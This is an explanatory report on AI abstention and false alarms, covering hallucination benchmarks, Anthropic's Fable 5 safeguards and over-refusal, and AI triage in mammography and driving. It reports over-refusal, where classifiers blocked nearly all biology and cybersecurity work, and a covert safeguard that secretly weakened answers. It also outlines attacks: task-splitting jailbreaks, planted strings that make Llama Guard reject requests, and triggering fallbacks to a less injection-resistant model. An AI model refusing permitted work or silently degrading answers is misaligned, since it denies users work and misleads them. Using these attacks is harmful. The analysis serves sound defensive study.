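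Broader training data can make an even larger difference. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on paintings, cartoons and other renderings of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 88.9% and the older network 37.7%.

More recent results are mixed. The 2025 test with geometric masks showed that the number of training images is a poor guide by itself. But the Korean skin classifier was right about nearly all the photographs from a new hospital, so a change of hospital doesn't always cause problems.

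For damaged images and images from new hospitals, making the model robust looks like the better first step. It removes errors that a confidence flag would often miss, and nobody has to handle rejected cases. But it can't help with a disease that isn't on the classifier's list. The system has to abstain in those cases, even though the flags work poorly when the new disease resembles a familiar one.

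### Questions that have no answer

Language models receive many inputs of this kind. If a user writes that pens cost $2 each and asks how much Maria spent on pens, a model can't work out the answer, however capable it is. The right response is that the number of pens is missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining on such questions than smaller ones. Scale has improved most other abilities, but this result suggests that it may not fix this problem. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. Carefully written instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

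*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to act on it by abstaining. If that is generally true, developers could train the model to abstain based on this representation, or add a detector that reads the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does for harmful requests. Either should be easier than teaching a model to recognise unanswerable questions from scratch.

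### Facts that a model doesn't know

A question can also have a perfectly good answer that the model never learned. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures what models do in this situation with questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

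If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 300, its rate is 100 in 400, or 25%. The rate leaves out the right answers and measures how often the model answered the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining.

The rates vary widely among leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported late-October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

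The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of these figures are enough to calculate the rest. The table does this for four models, so some entries are approximate. The last column is the selective risk, excluding partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Errors among answers given |
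|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of these four models, but it also guessed the most. Gemini 4 Argon's share of correct answers was 20 percentage points lower, but its net score was the same because it was almost never wrong. Users might prefer Fable if they can easily check the answers, and Argon if they can't.

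The hallucination rate is an imperfect measure, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, the ones it didn't answer correctly, and these are likely to be more obscure for a very knowledgeable model. But obscurity can't explain a range from 4% to 59%, particularly since a model has good reason to abstain when a question is obscure.

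The Gemini models also suggest that developers can change this behaviour quickly. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test, in November 2025. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that most models were getting right, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable. But right answers don't enter the rate, so the removal probably accounts for little of the fall to 4%.

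### Scoring that rewards guessing

Models likely guess partly because most tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy. Over 1,000 such questions, the model would gain about 100 points and make about 900 false statements. Artificial Analysis (2025) criticised this kind of grading when it introduced its own test. Training creates the same incentive if developers reward only correct final answers, which may partly explain why reasoning training made abstention worse.

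A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If a wrong answer loses *c* points and the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3 and above 90% with a penalty of 9. Chow's rule also gives a threshold of 90% when an abstention is penalized a tenth as much as an error.

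The penalty can completely reverse a ranking of models. The next table applies four penalties to the answers in the previous one.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

With no penalty, Fable ranks first and Argon last. With a penalty of 9, the order is fully reversed. The comparison is a little unfair to the models that guess, since they might have abstained more often if they had been told about the larger penalties.

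Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1, so its net score favours answering even when a model is only 51% sure. That threshold may suit a quiz, but it is far too low for a question about a drug dose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes stating the penalty in the question itself. A model trained and tested this way would have to learn to estimate how likely it is to be right, because no fixed habit of guessing or declining would score well at every penalty.

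## What false alarms cost

A heavier penalty for errors makes a system abstain more often, including on inputs it would have handled well. When the system screens for attackers, nearly everyone it stops is innocent, because attackers are rare.

### Rare attacks, frequent alarms

Suppose 10 of every million exchanges with a chatbot are malicious. A detector catches 95% of those and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, about the rate at which Anthropic's newest published classifiers flagged real traffic. It raises 9 or 10 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 54 is correct. If it instead flags 0.38% of the harmless exchanges, a figure equal to the rise in refusals Anthropic measured with its 2025 classifiers, it raises about 3,800 false alarms, and one alarm in 400 is correct.

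More generally, let π be the share of exchanges that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is tiny, this share depends almost entirely on *f*. Catching all 10 attacks instead of 95% of them would raise the share of correct alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

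A detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it causes about 53 needless refusals for each attack it stops, and those refusals do little harm compared with a serious attack. But the ratio worsens as designers tighten the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting raises the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. Per million exchanges, the detector then stops an average of 0.4 more attacks and raises 3,300 more false alarms, or 8,250 for each additional attack stopped.

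Small rates also add up for people who use a system often. If false alarms occurred at random, a user with 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one at the lower rate and a 32% chance at the higher rate. In practice, false alarms depend on the topic, so a virologist may see several a day while someone who asks for recipes may never see one.

### A deliberate safety margin

Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had offered to the public. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic, classifiers check Fable's exchanges for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). If a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker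 Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose the threshold for its cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic set them to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, as well as ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless.

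The margin protects against classifier mistakes and jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the harmful ones score 80 or more. With a threshold of 80, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 10 lets through a harmful request that would have scored 85. With a threshold of 60, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would have scored less than 70, all of them harmless. However, the lower threshold also means that honest users can't get an answer from Fable to requests that score between 60 and 80.

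Anthropic made Fable's margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and in biology it went further and blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it did so because helpful and harmful work can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's tests also suggested that Fable could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.

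### Who bears the 5%

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate for a particular user can be much higher or lower. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 sessions belong to biologists and security staff, and the safeguards interrupt 38 of those and 10 of the other 960. The overall rate is then 4.8%, and most people would rarely be interrupted, but the specialists could hardly use Fable for their work.

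Early reports from three defenders, the people Anthropic most wanted to help, fit this pattern. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, a security expert, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable passed his routine work on incident response and forensics to Opus 4.8.

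These are individual complaints, but testers found much the same. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, saw Fable refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The fallback made each false alarm much less disruptive than a refusal, because the user still got an answer from a capable model. But it was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who used Fable through its API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

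### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for requests about building frontier language models, such as those about the systems that train them. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the prompt, shifting the model's activations or adjusting some of its weights. Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals that might take fewer precautions. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

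The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, asked in Interconnects why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did in other fields. The next day the company said it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It then revised the system card to say that this safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others.

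The critics had a good argument even though the affected share was tiny. A user who sees a false alarm can reword the request, try another model or complain. If the safeguard weakens the answer without telling them, they may mistake it for the model's best effort and build on it. Nobody can tell which answers have been weakened, so anyone working in the field has reason to doubt all of them. Anthropic would also have received fewer of the complaints that help it find false positives.

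Visible safeguards also have a drawback, because their notices show attackers which requests to reword. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifier.

### Suspension and return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. The order barred access by foreign nationals, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

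Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this account, the bypass unlocked only requests in the safety margin or the ambiguous ones beside it, and gave attackers nothing new. A wider margin makes such incidents more likely, because it blocks more harmless tasks that someone can unlock and report as a jailbreak.

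The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, programmers faced more false alarms so that the company could block a technique of little use to an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

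The company has since proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. Without a shared scale, the safest response to any public report of a jailbreak is to block more. Having one could reduce false alarms if it lets developers leave minor bypasses alone.

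### How the false alarms fell

Anthropic next addressed biology by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting outside experts and retraining the classifier. It announced the change on August 7 and reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

The benefit went mainly to doctors, nurses and people with everyday questions, such as those about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the specialists whose experience the original average had hidden gained the least.

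Version 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards in an average session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still wasn't allowed to write exploits or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

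Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking than Fable 5, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). The new safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They also seemed no easier to defeat. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test, and an automated attacker with 400 calls per task did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

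Version 5.2, released in November, cut the number of blocks again. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two fields, about three quarters of 5.1's blocks must have been in cybersecurity. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust.

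| Change | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| August retraining | – | about 85% fewer |
| Version 5.1, compared with Fable 5 | about 60% fewer | – |
| Version 5.2, compared with 5.1 | about 60% fewer | about 40% fewer |
| Combined | about 84% fewer | about 91% fewer |

The combined figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. Some of the drop may also come from specialists who stopped asking Fable about their work. Even so, Anthropic removed most of the interruptions in five months without a measured loss of security. Many of the early false alarms therefore came from a hastily built classifier and a broad policy, and better training data could remove them.

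Some false alarms will be harder to remove. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each harmless on their own, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a type of vulnerability. Only four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each with the help of a second, weaker model. If the classifiers judged each request separately, they would have to block ordinary programming and teaching to stop this method.

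### What the safeguards did to test scores

The safeguards made it hard for outsiders to measure Fable 5. When Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable's place. Artificial Analysis counted those answers toward Fable's score, and Fable still came first. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over.

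The largest effect was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, Vals AI recorded 93.18% accuracy and ranked Fable second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, accuracy fell to 55.56% and Fable ranked 94th. The difference of 37.62 percentage points is the share of questions that the classifiers flagged and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the classifiers must have flagged more than a third of the test. On Vals AI's broader index, the same change in scoring changed the result by only 0.22 percentage points.

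So the loss depends on both the subject and the fallback. A student with a chemistry question would have lost little, since the fallback, Opus 4.8, usually answered correctly. A developer whose software had no fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of chemistry questions.

Later versions allow a more direct measurement because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The smaller gap on the second test shows that the safeguards can lower performance very little on some technical work, but it doesn't prove that they improved between versions, because the tests differ.

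The rules that came with the safeguards also hindered testing. Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. Businesses with confidential data also had to accept the retention or not use the models, until Anthropic offered exceptions.

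### An earlier release or fewer false alarms

In its defence, Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months for everyone. The retrained classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which supports this claim. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company called itself "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected needless fallbacks to decline.

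This argument is strong when the fallback is visible. If Anthropic had waited, a biologist would have used Opus 4.8 for everything. With the early release, the biologist still used Opus 4.8 for biology but could use Fable for everything else. Nobody lost access to anything they had before, and most users got a better model about two months sooner.

The argument is weaker in other respects. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so a customer who switched to it for technical work could pay more only to find out what it wouldn't do. The argument doesn't justify the hidden safeguard at all, because a visible one would have allowed the same launch date. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch early, having filed confidentially to go public just over a week before. An early release is also safe only if the broad classifiers stop attackers. At launch, an outside bounty programme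 had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

### Refusals that come from training

A model with no detector can also refuse harmless requests, because safety training may teach it to react to alarming words. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to test for this, using safe questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues compared many models on a much larger test, OR-Bench. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests usually refused a larger share of harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

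The leading models now do far better. The table shows results from the Fable 5.1 system card for requests in seven languages on 16 sensitive subjects. Anthropic switched off its production classifiers for these tests, so the figures describe the models' own behaviour. "With instructions" means the model also had the standing instructions Anthropic uses on Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely, with instructions | Harmless requests refused, with instructions |
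|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, they prevented about 49 bad replies per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about 3 needless refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. That is a good trade-off if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If only one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful, the instructions cause about 70 needless refusals for each bad reply they prevent.

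However, a model can refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. With instructions, Fable 5.1 was as safe as Fable 5 and refused about 40% fewer harmless requests. Sonnet 5 was less safe than either and refused more harmless requests.

Fable 5 itself refused about one harmless request in 10,000 without instructions, but the system sold to the public blocked almost all of biology. Over-refusal scores that leave out the detectors can therefore badly understate how often users are refused. In other systems, such as the small reasoning models described earlier, training causes the over-refusal.

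Defences can also worsen the answers a model does give, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, collected 279,000 attacks through an online game and compared defences on both security and usefulness to honest users. They found that defences inside the language model, such as added instructions, can make it less useful even when it refuses nothing. Similarly, hardened image classifiers make more errors on ordinary pictures. A detector mostly affects the people it flags, whereas a hardened model may give everyone slightly worse results without any notice.

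### When abstention widens gaps between groups

Even if a system abstains only because it is unsure, it can burden some groups more than others. Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2020 that abstaining can raise a classifier's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. Accuracy gaps between groups grew on all five of the image and text datasets they studied.

This happens when a classifier has learned a shortcut. In one of the datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. It then gives a waterbird photographed on land the wrong label with high confidence. If it does recognise the bird, the conflicting background lowers its confidence. Abstaining at low confidence therefore removes the right answers for waterbirds on land and keeps the wrong ones.

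In the following invented example, a classifier labels 900 typical pictures and 100 unusual ones, then abstains on the 200 with the lowest confidence.

| Group | Errors if it answers everything | Pictures it abstains on | Errors among those | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 54 of 900 | 150 | 45 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Unusual | 55 of 100 | 50 | 20 | 55% | 70% |
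| All | 109 of 1,000 | 200 | 65 | 10.9% | 5.5% |

The overall error rate halves, but the unusual group gets an answer half as often as before, and those answers are wrong more often. An engineer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this. If the groups were patients, those in the unusual group would wait longer for a person to read their scans, and the machine would be wrong more often on the scans it did read.

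Jones and colleagues proved that, when the distribution of confidence scores has a certain regular shape, abstaining more makes the remaining answers more accurate for groups whose accuracy before any abstention is above 50%, and less accurate for groups below 50%. Groups that start with higher accuracy also tend to gain more, which widens the accuracy gap between groups.

The best remedy they found was to first train models to do well on the worst-off group, so that all groups had similar accuracy with no abstentions. Abstaining then helped every group. In this case, fair abstention requires a more robust model, and designers can't get the same result by adjusting a single threshold. They also can't see the problem unless they record the group of each test example, which many datasets leave out.

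### False alarms that someone causes on purpose

An attacker may want to cause a false alarm. If a detector stops the system whenever it detects suspicious text, anyone who can add such text to its input can deny service to someone else. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a planted string of about 30 characters could make Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter from Meta, reject over 97% of a user's requests.

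Assistants that read outside material are the most exposed to false alarms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover files, web search results and the assistant's memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a fallback to a weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back, and the same text may set off the checks again. A security analyst could trigger a fallback accidentally by opening a report on malicious software, and someone who wanted to disrupt an automated service could trigger one deliberately.

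A fallback limits the damage from a false alarm, but only if the second model is at least as resistant to attack as the first. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8, and prompt injections succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 in the Gray Swan test described earlier. In principle, an attacker could trigger the fallback and then attack the less resistant model. Designers can reduce both risks by checking outside material separately and discarding any suspicious document, so the user's request can go ahead.

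False alarms can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, including some about biology, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It charges only in the categories where it has measured the fewest false positives, and doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. A biologist who sets off the classifier with a legitimate request still pays for it, even though the model they chose didn't answer.

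### Verified access

If most false alarms fall on users in a few professions, a developer can verify who these users are and loosen the safeguards for them. Suppose that 400 of the 500 false alarms in the opening example come from security staff. If the company verifies all of these staff and stops flagging their work, 100 false alarms remain, and the share of alarms that are correct rises from 1.9% to 8.7%. This improvement comes from information about the user that isn't in the text of a request, rather than from a better classifier.

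Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biological research. Verified users can get Mythos with looser safeguards in their own field, while the other safeguards stay in place. Axios reports that OpenAI likewise lets only vetted researchers and partners use its cybersecurity models without restrictions.

Such programmes took much longer to set up than the safeguards. Security organisations in an existing partnership had Mythos 5 from the first day, but other defenders had to wait. In September, the cybersecurity programme still didn't include Mythos models, the biology programme had enrolled only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

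Verification also burdens honest users, who have to apply, supply evidence and wait. This is easier for a drug company than for a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad, and Anthropic offers the biology programme to organisations, according to its help page. The June suspension showed that the checks can become awkward when access depends on nationality. Some users may also prefer not to tell a company what they are working on.

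The programmes also create a new target, because an attacker who steals a verified account or works for a verified organisation faces fewer safeguards than unverified users do. Anthropic warns that state weapons programmes can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and they may also be able to supply convincing credentials. Verified users therefore still need some monitoring, though a company can do more of it afterwards, without interrupting their work.

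Developers can avoid some of the vetting by restricting what a tool does instead of who can use it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks their repair, uses Mythos 5.2 and is open to business customers outside the verification programme. Users get the model's skill at finding flaws but can't ask it for anything else. Pfister and colleagues also found that narrowing what an application does is an effective way to make it both secure and useful. But a narrow tool can serve only the needs its makers foresaw, so a researcher with a new kind of question would still have to apply for access.

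## When abstaining is safer in high-stakes use

The safety of abstaining depends mostly on the fallback. A system that reads mammograms can leave a scan until a radiologist is free, but a self-driving car in a motorway lane has no time to wait for a person to step in. Two systems that are equally unsure of their inputs can therefore need opposite rules.

### Weighing an error against the fallback

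Let *p* be the chance that the system would be wrong on an input it flags, and *L* the cost of an error. If the system answers anyway, the expected cost is *pL*. The fallback takes time and staff, which together cost *D*, and it makes its own errors with probability *q*. Abstaining is the safer choice when

*pL* > *D* + *qL*.

Chow's rule treats the whole right-hand side as one fixed penalty. Splitting that penalty into its parts and rearranging gives (*p* − *q*)*L* > *D*. If the fallback is wrong as often as the system on the flagged inputs, abstaining gains nothing, however severe the errors are. The fallback can be a person or an existing rule. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), for example, describes treatment rules that defer to a human expert or a trusted baseline policy when the evidence is weak.

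In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the classifier abstained on 200 and would have misread 60 of them, so *p* is 30%. If a radiologist would misread 10% of the same 200, a misreading costs as much as 1,000 readings, and the wait and the radiologist's time together cost as much as 5 readings, then answering costs an average of 300 readings per flagged scan and abstaining costs 105. The wait and the radiologist's time would have to cost more than 40 times as much for answering to be better.

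For a car, whether abstaining is safer depends on where the car is. Suppose it can't identify an object ahead, and driving on carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that would cost $1 million. Pulling over at an empty kerb costs the passenger $20 in lost time and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash. Stopping in the fast lane also costs $20 in lost time, but carries a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone drives into the car.

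| Situation | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of the fallback | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, radiologist available | 300 readings | 105 readings | Abstain |
| Car beside an empty kerb | $100 | $30 | Pull over |
| Car in the fast lane | $100 | $520 | Drive on |

These numbers are invented, but they show a real difficulty. A detector that scores only the object in the camera image would give both driving cases the same score, so any fixed threshold would be wrong in one of them.

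### Scans that can wait

Breast screening suits abstention well because radiologists already read the scans, and a delay of a few days does little harm compared with a missed cancer.

In 2023, Google researchers introduced CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use an AI model's reading of a scan or pass the scan to clinicians. It learns at which AI confidence scores clinicians do better than the AI, using past cases that record the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. This amounts to estimating *p* and *q* from data. Compared with a British programme in which two people read each scan, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, the gains were smaller and appeared with only three of five commercial AI systems. The researchers used records of old cases, so they did not observe clinicians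 reading scans that CoDoC had passed on.

Later studies tested AI triage on women attending screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the AI group's scans went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, which fits the reported 44% cut in workload. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply.

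*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) mainly compared the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, just inside the 20% margin that the researchers had set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. A radiologist still read every scan, so an AI error did harm only if the radiologist also missed the cancer.

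A Spanish trial of 31,301 women went further and tested a method that treated scans the AI rated low-risk as normal, with no human reading. For comparison, radiologists also read every scan in the usual way. The trial's abstract, carried by France's Institut national du cancer, reports a 63.6% lower workload with the AI method. For every 1,000 women, the AI method found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* also covers the trial.

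The table also includes two studies without random assignment, one from Denmark's national programme and one of ordinary practice in Germany (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The Swedish detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the MASAI trial.

| Country | Reading workload with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Without AI | Women recalled with AI |
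|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 44% lower | 6.1 | 5.1 | about 8% more, possibly by chance |
| Spain | 64% lower | 7.3 | 6.3 | about 15% more |
| Germany | – | 6.7 | 5.7 | about 2% fewer |
| Denmark | 34% lower | 8.2 | 7.0 | about 20% fewer |

Other programmes may not find more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies covering more than a million examinations and found almost the same detection rate with AI as with two human readers. It identifies MASAI as the only clear exception among the triage studies.

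The amount of work saved also depends on where the triage threshold is set. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calls the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology", because whoever sets the threshold decides how many scans get less attention. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two settings. One would have saved 44% of the work but missed one cancer that two readers had found, while the other would have saved 37% and missed none.

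### How well people handle the cases they receive

These studies measure the whole process, so they don't give *q*, the radiologists' error rate on the scans the AI passes to them. An older study of German screening data comes closer. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the AI alone caught 84.6% of cancers and the average radiologist caught 87.2%. When the AI cleared the scans it was confident about and radiologists read the rest, the combination caught 89.8% and raised fewer false alarms than either alone. But the AI assisted the radiologists with the remaining scans, so some of the gain may have come from that help.

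Combining people and AI works only if they make different errors, and there is some evidence that they do. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of group diagnosis found that people often knew the right answer when the AI failed.

A system that abstains but still shows its best guess could lose this advantage, because a wrong guess may mislead the person reviewing the case. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In 2022, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested hiding the AI's answer from people checking wildlife photographs. Participants did best when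 they knew that the AI had deferred but couldn't see its answer. Clinicians may react differently, but hiding the guess on deferred cases has little downside.

### Cars that have to stop somewhere

An automated car's usual fallback is a minimal-risk manoeuvre. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, describes the goal as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive to a car park, though the safer places usually take more driving to reach.

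Some cars first prompt the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the stopping manoeuvre begins, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. If the driver does not respond, the software therefore has to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after the prompt.

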